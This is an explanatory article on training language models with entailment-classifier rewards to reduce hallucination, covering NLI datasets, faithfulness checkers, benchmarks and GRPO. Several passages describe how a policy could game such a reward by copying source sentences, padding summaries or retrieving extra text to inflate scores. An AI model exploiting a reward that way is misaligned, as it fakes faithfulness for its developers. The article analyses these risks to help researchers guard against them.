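# Entailment classifiers as rewards for training language models to hallucinate less

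## Background: hallucination, entailment and reinforcement learning

A language model hallucinates when it states as fact something that its source or the facts do not support. One way to reduce hallucination is to train the model with an entailment classifier, a second model that estimates how likely it is that one text supports another. The language model writes a text, the classifier scores whether the source supports it, and the score serves as a reward. This training makes the language model more likely to write text that the source supports. Much of the early work concerned news summaries, and researchers have since applied the idea to long answers that draw on supplied documents.

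Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) give an example of hallucination in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. T5, a Google language model, summarized a BBC news article and wrote that operating profits had fallen "for the second year in a row". The article mentions one recent decline in earnings and a warning from the previous year, but no earlier fall. The summary is fluent and on topic, so a reader without the article would have no reason to doubt it.

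### Faithfulness and factuality

A text is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true, whether or not the source supports it. The "second year" claim is unfaithful, even if the company's accounts would confirm it. It may still be factual, since profits may well have fallen the year before too.

Another example from Roit and colleagues shows the difference between factuality and faithfulness more clearly. An article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without his job title, and the model's summary described him as the Irish Ambassador. The title was correct, so the addition was factual, but it was unfaithful because the article did not contain it. A summary can also be faithful but false, as when it repeats an incorrect figure from the article.

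An entailment classifier receives only the source and the text, so it can judge only faithfulness. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) compared a classifier's scores with human judgements of summaries of 500 BBC articles. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.431 with faithfulness and 0.264 with factuality. ROUGE, the usual measure of word overlap with a reference summary, reached at best 0.197 and 0.125. The classifier's correlations are modest, and it was an old model trained on pairs of single sentences rather than whole articles, but its scores tracked faithfulness more closely than factuality, as expected.

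Researchers disagree about whether a true but unsupported addition to a summary is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they improve the summary, as when a sports report benefits from its writer's knowledge of the game. Roit and colleagues hold that a model should not add details that the article does not state. An entailment reward implements the stricter view because it has no access to the outside facts that would show an addition to be true.

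Papers also define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents information in the source and extrinsic if it adds information that the source does not contain. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for any unfaithfulness to supplied material and "extrinsic" for errors in the model's own knowledge. O'Malley's title would be extrinsic under the first definition and intrinsic under the second. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), avoids this ambiguity by dividing hallucinations into those of faithfulness and those of factuality.

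### Natural language inference

Entailment classifiers grew out of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the first very large NLI dataset, with 570,152 pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

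Their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it must be true if the premise is. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise doesn't establish either. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

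An entailment classifier can check a summary by taking the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The claim about a second year of falling profits is then neutral, and a claim that profits had risen would be a contradiction. Both are unfaithful, so for this purpose the two labels can be merged into a single class, "not entailed". Bowman and colleagues also merged them when they tested systems that handle only two classes.

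The line between entailment and neutral therefore matters a great deal, but it is blurry. When Bowman and colleagues had other workers relabel about a tenth of the pairs, agreement was lowest for neutral, at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This is partly because NLI is looser than logical proof. The instructions told workers to use the caption "and what you know about the world", which they needed to do even to infer that dogs are animals. But relying on outside knowledge can also mean accepting facts that the source never contained. Roit and colleagues found that their classifier had accepted most of the small additions of names, numbers and roles that human raters rejected, and they suspect that the classifier's stored knowledge interfered.

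In principle, a document entails any faithful summary of it. Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document does not support, and they exempt paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document. Everything in a summary without hallucinations therefore follows from the document. One unsupported detail is enough to break entailment, even if the document supports the rest of the sentence.

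A summary can be entailed by its article and still be poor, because entailment does not measure completeness, relevance or coherence. If an article entails two claims together, it also entails either one alone, so deleting a claim can never make a supported summary unsupported. Maynez and colleagues point out that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a model can get a high entailment score by copying that sentence. This is still a problem. According to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), copied sentences are so rarely unsupported that a reward for support encourages a model to copy.

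### Why a reward is wanted

Most summarisation models first learn by imitating reference summaries. Supervised training makes each word of the reference more probable given the article and the preceding words, whether or not the article supports that word. If the references contain unsupported claims, the model learns to produce unsupported claims too.

Many reference summaries in XSum, a widely used news dataset, contain facts that are missing from the text they are meant to summarise. XSum pairs 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the article's own introductory sentence, which the dataset's makers separated from the rest of the text, and journalists put facts in that sentence that they do not repeat later. Maynez and colleagues asked three annotators to mark unsupported words in the references for 500 articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at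 least one word as hallucinated, which left 23.1% faithful. Later work often cites the figure as 20%. Roit and colleagues got a similar result when they had raters assess the references for 100 XSum articles. The raters judged the summary fully supported 23.6% of the time.

Models trained on these references also learned to add unsupported details. Maynez and colleagues examined four systems and found hallucinations in 73.1% to 79.3% of their summaries, close to the rate in the references. The systems distorted information from the article more often than the journalists did, in 16.9% to 19.9% of summaries compared with 7.4% of references. Journalists usually know that the details they add are true. The systems lacked that knowledge, and annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google could confirm only about one in ten of the best system's hallucinated summaries.

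Those systems are long out of date, but newer models still hallucinate. Wang and colleagues note that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length hallucinate more than the models they started from. They also tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on questions about a supplied document. Before they trained it, only 47.1% of its answers were free of unsupported claims, as judged by another language model.

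One remedy is to remove the unfaithful references and train on the rest. This leaves less training data, and the model still learns only from texts that people wrote, not from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets it learn from those mistakes by scoring the text it generates. If the reward compares that text with the source, training needs no reference summaries, so documents that nobody has summarised can be used. Some earlier reinforcement-learning work compared the generated summary with the reference instead, so errors in the references also affected the reward.

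### From a reward to an update

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning starts from a model that can already do the task. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by sampling one token at a time. The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, such as an article and a request to summarise it, the policy samples one or more texts, and the reward function gives each text a number. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring texts more probable, and the cycle repeats with new samples from the updated policy. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is simpler than reinforcement learning for games or robots, because the whole text usually counts as one action with one reward and does not determine the next prompt.

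The usual objective has two parts. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is a text sampled from the policy, r is the reward and E is the average over prompts and samples. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the anchor model π₀, a frozen copy of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over text sampled from the policy. Suppose the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the anchor gives it 0.3. The difference in logarithms is about 0.69, so with β at 0.1 that token lowers the reward by about 0.07. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the anchor, which limits how much it can change to increase the reward.

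With an entailment reward, the KL penalty serves to preserve relevance and style. The reward does not measure either, so whatever the policy keeps of them comes from the anchor model. Lambert reports, however, that many setups for training reasoning models now switch the penalty off. Wang and colleagues also removed it in their training against hallucination, but they protected quality with separate penalties for garbled or repetitive text and for answers with little content.

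The algorithms that carry out the update share a basic step called the policy gradient. For each sampled token, the algorithm computes the change in parameters that would make the token more likely, then multiplies it by the advantage, which is roughly the reward minus a baseline, the expected reward. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without a baseline, a batch with only positive rewards would push up the probability of every sampled text, including the poor ones, and the policy would learn only from differences in the size of the push. Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise without changing the average direction of the update.

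Actor-critic methods learn the baseline. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that predicts, at each token, the reward the finished text will earn. Lambert gives the example of an answer that earns a reward of 0.73. The critic predicts 0.45 at the start and gradually raises its estimate to 0.73 by the end. The first token then has an advantage of 0.28 and the last has none, so most of the credit goes to the early tokens, where the critic's estimate was still low. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the best-known actor-critic method for language models, also limits how far one batch of samples can shift a token's probability. Roit and colleagues also used an actor-critic method. The drawback is that the critic is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token.

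Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without the critic. The policy samples a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and every token in the answer receives this same value. In its standard form GRPO subtracts the KL penalty directly in the training objective, instead of folding it into the reward.

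Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the article about falling profits, and a classifier gives them the scores below, which are made up for this example. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.316.

| Sampled summary | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits have fallen. | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.26 |
| Profits have fallen, after a warning last year. | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
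| Profits have fallen for the second year in a row. | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| The company has made its first loss. | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.26 |

The update makes the first two summaries more likely and the last two less likely. It favours the first twice as strongly as the second, even though the second is also supported and is more informative. In the third summary, the words "Profits have fallen" are faithful to the article but receive the same negative advantage as the unsupported words after them. This happens because plain GRPO does not do credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a text are responsible for its reward.

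Dividing by the standard deviation also means that scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 would produce exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts whose answers score nearly alike. One proposed variant drops the division, at the risk of learning too little from prompts where only one or two of the samples succeed. With an entailment classifier, differences of a hundredth may be only noise, and standard GRPO would give them as much weight as larger differences.

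## Choosing and testing the classifier

The first attempts to check summaries with NLI models went badly. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues tried a simpler method than reinforcement learning. A summariser wrote several candidate summaries of each news article, an NLI model scored them, and the highest-scoring one became the output. The summariser did not change, so any difference in the error rate came from the NLI model.

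### Why early NLI models failed

NLI models at the time were trained on pairs of single sentences, so Falke and colleagues compared each summary sentence with every sentence of the article. They kept the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averaged these maxima over the summary. They tested five models. Two were trained on SNLI, Bowman and colleagues' dataset of photo captions, and three on MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers several genres of speech and writing.

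The test used 107 articles for which the five candidates included both correct and incorrect summaries. The summariser's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. When BERT, the strongest of the NLI models, chose the summary, this fell to 28.0%. ESIM and InferSent lowered it by less than four percentage points, and the remaining two models chose incorrect summaries more often than the summariser did. The researchers then let ESIM choose among 100 candidates for each of 100 new articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. They did not have BERT available for this second test.

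They also gave each model one source sentence and two summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect. ESIM, the best model on this task, failed to rank the correct sentence higher in 32.4% of the 373 cases. People got 16.1% wrong, and random guessing would get 50% wrong.

One source sentence described a home that was built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife and had opened for inspection a day after his death. The incorrect summary said that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Every word of this summary appears in the source, and all five models gave it an entailment probability of at least 96%. InferSent gave the correct alternative, that the home was built for Fraser and his wife, only 34%.

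Falke and colleagues suspected that the training data differed too much from news text and that the models tended to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) pointed to another cause, which was that earlier researchers had used models trained on sentences to judge whole documents. That was true of the classifier Maynez and colleagues tested, but it cannot explain the failures in the reranking experiment, because Falke and colleagues had already split the articles into sentences.

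### Adversarial examples

If models rely on shortcuts, one remedy is to collect examples on which the shortcuts fail. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write such examples. Each writer received a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the current model would misclassify. After seeing the model's probabilities, the writer could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Two other people checked each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the results for the next round. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has three rounds.

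| Round | Model to fool | Source of the passages | Training examples | Confirmed model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, with round 1 and a fact-checking dataset added | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, with round 2 added | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions | 100,459 | 8.6% |

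RoBERTa is a stronger successor to BERT. Writers needed an average of 3.4 attempts in the first round and 6.4 in the later ones, so the models became harder to fool.

One passage from the second round defined a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer's hypothesis, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat," contradicts the passage but reuses its vocabulary, and the model labelled it an entailment. This is the same kind of mistake as with Fraser's home.

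To test whether models learn more from such examples than from ordinary ones, Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with ANLI, keeping the total the same. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on first-round examples and from 27.1% to 42.0% on third-round ones, with almost no change on SNLI and MultiNLI. On a separate test of numerical reasoning, adding ANLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6%. This gain matters for an entailment reward because wrong numbers are a common kind of hallucination.

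Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, reused the 373 cases from the earlier study. RoBERTa picked the correct sentence 78.6% of the time after training on MultiNLI and 82.6% after further training on ANLI, close to the human score of 83.9%. The gain from ANLI amounts to only 15 cases, and most of the improvement over ESIM's 67.6% came from the stronger base model. The model still made serious mistakes. In one source sentence, a man called Saleh described a militant who appears in several videos, and the model preferred the summary that said Saleh himself appears in them.

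### The TRUE benchmark

By 2022 researchers had many ways to measure faithfulness, but most had tested them on one task at a time. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) combines 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a source supports a text. Five contain summaries, three contain dialogue, two contain claims for fact-checking and one contains paraphrases. It converts all the judgements to two labels, supported or not.

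They compared methods by ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen supported text higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. As a percentage, it is 100 for a perfect method and 50 for guessing. It depends only on how a method ranks the texts, so it needs no threshold.

The NLI classifier was an 11-billion-parameter T5 model (T5-11B) trained on ANLI. It took the whole source as the premise and the whole generated text as the hypothesis.

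| Method | Basis of the score | Average ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the next three methods | Entailment and question answering | 86.0 |
| T5-11B trained on ANLI | Entailment, whole texts | 81.5 |
| SummaC | Entailment, pairs of sentences | 81.4 |
| Q² | Question answering | 80.7 |
| BARTScore | Probability of the text under a language model | 72.2 |
| QuestEval | Question answering | 71.4 |
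| BERTScore | Similarity of word representations | 71.4 |
| F1 | Word overlap | 63.8 |

These averages exclude the two fact-checking datasets because SummaC's NLI model was trained on them. Q² generates questions from the text, answers them from the source and compares the two sets of answers. Its average is close to that of the entailment methods, but it makes different mistakes, so averaging the three scores gained 4.5 points. When the average corrected an error, usually only one of the three methods had made it. Running all three on every sample during training would take a lot of compute, but a combination like this makes a good held-out checker, which evaluates the policy but is never used as its reward.

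The classifier's size mattered a good deal. A T5 model with 770 million parameters, also trained on ANLI, averaged 76.8. Errors in the labels explain part of the gap between these scores and 100. Honovich and colleagues examined 80 examples that all three leading methods got wrong and found that 35 had the wrong label, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. They also found subtle errors that the classifiers missed. According to one source text, "philately" is the English version of a French word, but all three methods accepted the claim that it is a French word.

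### Synthetic training data

ANLI's passages come mostly from Wikipedia, and people wrote its hypotheses to be difficult, so they do not resemble typical model output. Later researchers used large language models to produce data that is more varied or closer to the task.

*A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) introduces GNLI, a synthetic dataset of about 685,000 examples designed for variety. One language model wrote premises in 38 domains, including legal documents, recipes and product reviews, at lengths of about 21 or 60 words. A second model, tuned on MultiNLI, wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise. The researchers labelled 500 of the examples by hand, and the synthetic label matched the majority label in 80.4% of the cases that had a majority.

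In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used training data closer to the task. They trained T5 summarisers of five sizes, had each one summarise the same news articles, and used a 540-billion-parameter language model to label whether each article supported its summary. This produced 1.4 million labelled examples without any human-written summaries of those articles. The labels agreed with expert judgement in 89 of 100 cases. Adding the data to ANLI raised T5-11B's average on TRUE's five summary datasets from 82.7 to 87.8, above the 84.9 scored by the much larger model that supplied the labels.

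Hosseini and colleagues trained T5 models of three sizes on several datasets and tested them on all 11 parts of TRUE. The table gives the average ROC AUC.

| Training data | 60 million parameters | 770 million | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |
| TrueTeacher | not tested | not tested | 88.1 |

The smallest model learned almost nothing useful from ANLI, since its score of 51.8 is barely better than guessing. The medium model trained on GNLI beat the largest one trained on ANLI with about a fourteenth of the parameters, which greatly reduces the compute needed for a reward that has to score thousands of samples at every step. Hosseini and colleagues did not release GNLI, but the TrueTeacher data and model are public.

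### Checking text against long documents

Most classifiers accept only a limited amount of text, and their accuracy falls before they reach the limit. Honovich and colleagues found that their three leading methods did worse when the source was longer than 200 tokens, although the T5-11B classifier still had an ROC AUC above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 tokens. Support checkers, which are built specifically to compare claims with documents, usually split the source and combine the pieces' scores.

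SummaC splits both texts into sentences. Its simpler version, like the 2019 reranking experiment, takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. The other version passes all the scores for a summary sentence through a small trained network. Laban and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 74.4% for this version on six datasets, five points above earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts that a classifier accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects.

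Splitting the source into sentences fails when a claim combines facts from different places. AlignScore, a checker from 2023, instead splits the source into pieces of about 350 words, takes the highest score across the pieces for each claim sentence, and averages the results. In *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), Wang, Kulkarni and Qi explain that AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples converted from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation. They cleaned this data, much of which was noisy, kept about a tenth, and trained a better checker.

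*MiniCheck* (2024) presents a checker of the same name, trained specifically to combine facts. Its developers split a claim into simple facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that support it only when read together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these sentences, which supports the claim, and further documents with one of the sentences missing. GPT-4 judged that 53% of the further documents still supported the claim, so the developers discarded those and kept the rest as unsupported examples. One claim, for example, gave the capacity of the Tijuana Stadium as 3,000. The supporting document stated that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and that a renovation had doubled its capacity. Without the sentence about the renovation, the document no longer supports the claim.

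A second method started from real news articles. GPT-4 summarised part of an article in one sentence, the developers deleted the article's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 judged which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. The two methods yielded 14,000 examples, and the developers added 21,000 from ANLI. The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters and reads the source in pieces of about 500 words. It accepts a sentence if any piece supports it.

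The developers tested MiniCheck on 10 datasets, mostly of text written by recent language models. It reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3% at the time, while AlignScore reached 70.4%. A model of the same size and design trained only on ANLI reached 61.4%. The ANLI-trained classifier's good results on TRUE's shorter texts are therefore a poor guide to how such models perform on documents. Vectara's HHEM also scores how well a source supports a text.

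*MiniCheck* makes two simplifications that also affect its use as a reward. It checks each sentence without the ones before it, so the meaning of "he" or "the company" may be unclear. It also assumes that one document is enough to support each claim. The developers tried rewriting sentences to make them self-contained. This did not help on their datasets, but they expect it to matter for longer and more complex answers. Splitting sentences into separate facts before checking them multiplied the cost by two to four without consistently improving results.

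### Three known biases

Better training has reduced classifiers' tendency to treat word overlap as entailment, but has not removed it. One of TRUE's datasets, PAWS, contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words and often different meanings. In one pair, the first sentence credits Tommy Lee with producing some tracks and Michael Beinhorn with the drums, and the second swaps the two names. A plain measure of word overlap has an ROC AUC of 51.1 on PAWS, about the same as guessing. T5-11B trained on ANLI has 86.4, so this large classifier clearly does more than count shared words. But when Nie and colleagues added ANLI to the training data of RoBERTa, a smaller model, its accuracy on a test for reliance on word overlap barely changed, going from 67.9% to 67.4%. A classifier biased towards overlap favours copied sentences, because they overlap most with the source.

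Another bias comes from the way people write hypotheses. Workers who need a false sentence may add a negation, so a model can learn to predict contradiction from the word "not" without reading the premise. Nie and colleagues measured this by training RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 71.8% of SNLI correctly, while guessing among the three labels would get about a third right. The same model did no better than guessing on ANLI. But a hypothesis-only model that was also trained on ANLI got 46.3% and 42.8% on the second and third rounds, only slightly below the 48.9% and 44.4% of the full model, which also saw the premises. In a reward, this bias would let some phrasings score well whatever the source contains.

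Scores can also rise with the length of the source. When a checker compares a sentence with each piece of the source and keeps the highest score, adding a piece can raise that score but never lower it. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts an unsupported sentence 2% of the time when it compares the sentence with one unrelated piece. If the mistakes are independent, it will wrongly accept the sentence 18% of the time over ten pieces and 64% over fifty. Real mistakes are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but the error rate still rises with the number of pieces. A policy that can influence how much text goes into the source, for example by searching for documents, could therefore raise its reward just by retrieving more.

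### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

Benchmarks test a classifier on text that other models wrote in the past. The policy writes different text, and a classifier's accuracy can drop sharply when the text changes. Gekhman and colleagues compared several ways of making training data from CNN and Daily Mail articles. One of them, Falsesum, creates errors by replacing phrases in human-written summaries. A T5-11B classifier trained on Falsesum scored 87.2 on summaries of articles from the same two outlets and 69.7 on summaries of BBC articles. The ANLI-trained model scored 81.1 on the first set and 85.0 on the second. Someone who tested only on CNN and Daily Mail summaries would have chosen the classifier that did much worse on BBC summaries.

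TrueTeacher's own data did well on both, at 86.2 and 85.7. Gekhman and colleagues attributed its advantage over Falsesum about equally to more accurate labels and the use of real model output. The gain from real output is a reason to include text from the policy, or from similar models, in the classifier's training data. In the TrueTeacher data, the smallest summariser wrote unsupported summaries 68% of the time and the largest 14%, so a classifier trained mainly on output from weak models gets few examples of the rarer errors that strong models make.

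Averages also hide large differences between tasks. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 86.2% on reasoning steps checked against Wikipedia but 59.0% on answers to experts' questions, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4 scored about the same on those answers, at 59.2%. Despite their good averages, a developer training a model to answer specialists' questions would get little useful signal from either.

The deeper problem is that training changes the text the classifier has to judge. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts a kind of sentence that appears once in a thousand. On a benchmark, this lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. During training, each such sentence receives a high reward, so the policy writes more of them and the error can become common.

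Even choosing among finished texts creates some of this pressure. In the 2019 experiment, selecting summaries with ESIM slightly reduced the share of incorrect ones when there were five candidates per article, but raised it from 26 to 29 in a hundred when there were 100 candidates. The two tests used different articles, and the rise could be due to chance. But it would also be expected if a larger pool contains more texts that are wrong in ways the classifier does not detect.

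### Tests to run before training

The most informative test uses the policy's own output. Raters label a sample of its sentences as supported or unsupported, and the developer compares these labels with the classifier's scores. Suppose the raters label 900 of 1,000 sentences supported and 100 unsupported. The invented counts below show the classifier's results at two thresholds.

| Raters' label | Accepted at 0.5 | Rejected at 0.5 | Accepted at 0.9 | Rejected at 0.9 |
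|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (900) | 855 | 45 | 720 | 180 |
| Unsupported (100) | 40 | 60 | 15 | 85 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier agrees with the raters on 915 sentences, an accuracy of 91.5%, but accepting every sentence would give 90%. Balanced accuracy is more informative. The classifier's is (95% + 60%) / 2 = 77.5%, while accepting every sentence would give 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers ordinary accuracy to 80.5% but raises balanced accuracy to 82.5%.

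The stricter threshold removes 25 of the 40 false acceptances, but 135 more supported sentences lose their reward. This may be worthwhile for a reward, even if it might not be for a benchmark, because the policy can learn to produce more of whatever the classifier wrongly accepts. False rejections are also harmful, since they discourage the policy from writing faithful sentences. At 0.9, 180 of the 265 rejected sentences (68%) are supported.

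This share grows as training succeeds. If only 20 sentences in 1,000 are unsupported and the classifier's error rates stay the same, it will reject 196 supported sentences and 17 unsupported ones, so 92% of the penalties will fall on supported sentences. A threshold that suits the starting policy may therefore be too strict later. Using the raw score as the reward removes the need for a threshold, but some unsupported sentences will still score high and some supported ones will score low.

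The sample needs enough unsupported sentences to estimate the detection rate well. With 100 of them, a measured rate of 60% is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. Another useful test is to draw many answers to each prompt, keep the one the classifier scores highest, and have raters label the kept answers. This takes little effort and imitates the way training favors high-scoring answers. If the highest-scoring answers are no more faithful than average ones, training on the score is unlikely to help.

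Minimal edits test whether the classifier detects small but important changes. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi took a supported claim about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise and changed her name to "Mari Louze". AlignScore's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. In another claim they changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft", which means the same, and the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02. Their own checker, trained on synthetic examples of such edits, gave 0.44 to the claim with the wrong name and 0.86 to the one with the reformatted number.

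A developer can make these tests automatically. A program finds the names, dates and quantities in supported sentences, and a language model rewrites those details. Some rewrites should change the classifier's verdict, such as "100" to "101", and others should not, such as "100" to "one hundred". Swapping the roles of two people, as in the error about Saleh, tests whether the classifier relies on word overlap.

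The developer can expose the other biases by changing the source. If sentences keep high scores when paired with an unrelated document, their scores depend only on their wording. To test for length, the developer can add irrelevant paragraphs to a source that does not support the sentence and see whether the score rises. The developer should also move the supporting passage to different positions. If the checker splits the source into pieces, these should include positions where the passage crosses a boundary between two pieces, because the checker may miss it there.

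A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the sentences it scores near 0.9 are supported. To check this, the developer can group the labelled sentences by score and compare each group's average score with the share that raters marked as supported. A classifier can rank texts well and still fail this test. When *MiniCheck* used a fixed threshold instead of tuning one for each dataset, the balanced accuracy of SummaC's trained version fell by 9.2 points, which indicates that the same score meant different things on different datasets. The MiniCheck model's balanced accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

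The developers also note that most checkers return scores close to 0 or 1, so the scores for answers to the same prompt may often differ only by tiny amounts, which standard GRPO magnifies.

The last test is speed. MiniCheck took about 18 minutes on one GPU to check the roughly 13,000 claims in its benchmark, judging by the reported cost of $0.24 at $0.80 an hour. An 11-billion-parameter NLI model needed more than nine GPU-hours. A training step with 64 prompts and eight five-sentence answers per prompt would produce 2,560 sentences to check. At those rates, checking them would take MiniCheck about three and a half GPU-minutes and the larger model almost two GPU-hours. Newer hardware is faster, and longer sources take more time because they contain more pieces, so the developer should time the classifier on documents as long as those in the training set.

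## Training a summariser on a whole-output entailment reward

An entailment reward needs a premise. The first researchers to train with such a reward used a human-written text for the same input rather than the source document, which is the obvious choice.

### Reference texts as the premise

In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2017) trained a model to describe short videos. An NLI classifier cannot take a video as its premise, but it can take any of the 20 or 40 captions that people had written for each video. The usual reward for this task was CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a generated caption shares with the reference captions. CIDEr is high for "a man is playing football" even if the man in the reference is playing basketball, because the rest of the caption still matches.

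Their solution was to penalise captions that no reference entailed. The classifier had learned from SNLI, whose premises are also captions, and it was 92% accurate on entailment between captions. Pasunuru and Bansal ran it with each reference as the premise and kept the highest entailment probability, which they called Ent. On their main dataset, MSR-VTT, the new reward was

CIDEnt = CIDEr − 0.45 if Ent is below 0.33, and CIDEr otherwise

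The penalty roughly equals the starting model's average CIDEr score. During training, the model once wrote that a man and a whale were swimming in a pool, where the reference had a man and a woman. The caption had a CIDEr of 1.93 and an Ent of 0.02, so the penalty cut the reward to 1.48. That is more than three times the starting model's average, so phrase overlap still determined most of the reward.

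The correction still helped a little. Training on CIDEr alone raised the average CIDEr score from 0.446 to 0.510, and training on CIDEnt raised it to 0.517. When people compared the two models' captions for 250 videos, they found the CIDEnt model's caption more relevant for 18.4% of the videos and the CIDEr model's for 11.6%. They saw no difference for the remaining 70%.

A year later the same researchers turned to news summaries. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, took the reference summary as the premise and each sentence of the generated summary as a hypothesis. Their reward was

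Entail = average entailment probability × (tokens in the summary ÷ tokens in the reference)

The reward includes the length factor because very short sentences received misleadingly high entailment scores. If the reference has 50 tokens, a 25-token summary with an average entailment probability of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.45, while a 60-token summary with an average of 0.6 receives 0.72. The factor discourages short summaries, but it has no upper limit, so it can also reward padding.

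On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, this reward raised the average entailment score from 27.2% to 29.0%. A reward based on ROUGE, with no entailment classifier, raised it to 28.2%. The summaries also copied less, with the share of new four-word sequences rising from 8.8% to 10.3%. Human judges preferred a version of the model to an earlier system, by 55 summaries to 34 on relevance, but that version also had a ROUGE reward that gave more weight to important words, so the preference cannot be credited to entailment alone.

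Pasunuru and Bansal justified using the reference summary as the premise by transitivity. They argued that if the article entails the reference and the reference entails the generated summary, then the article entails the generated summary. They also tried the full article as the premise, but it worked less well, most likely because their classifier had not been trained on premises that long. The classifier was weak by later standards, with an accuracy of 74.5% on MultiNLI.

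The argument fails if the reference itself contains unsupported claims, because the policy then earns a reward for repeating them. This would happen often on XSum, where raters found fewer than a quarter of the references fully supported. Even with a perfect reference, a summary may include a detail that is in the article but not in the reference. The reference does not entail that detail, so the reward treats it like a hallucination.

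### The article as the premise

Roit and colleagues removed the reference summary from the reward. By 2023 they could use the ANLI-trained T5-11B classifier, which accepts a whole article as its premise and had done well on the TRUE benchmark.

The method, called reinforcement learning from entailment feedback, starts by fine-tuning T5 with supervised learning on XSum's articles and reference summaries until its ROUGE score stops improving. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, a frozen copy becomes the anchor model, and a third copy, with its last layer changed to output a single number, becomes the critic.

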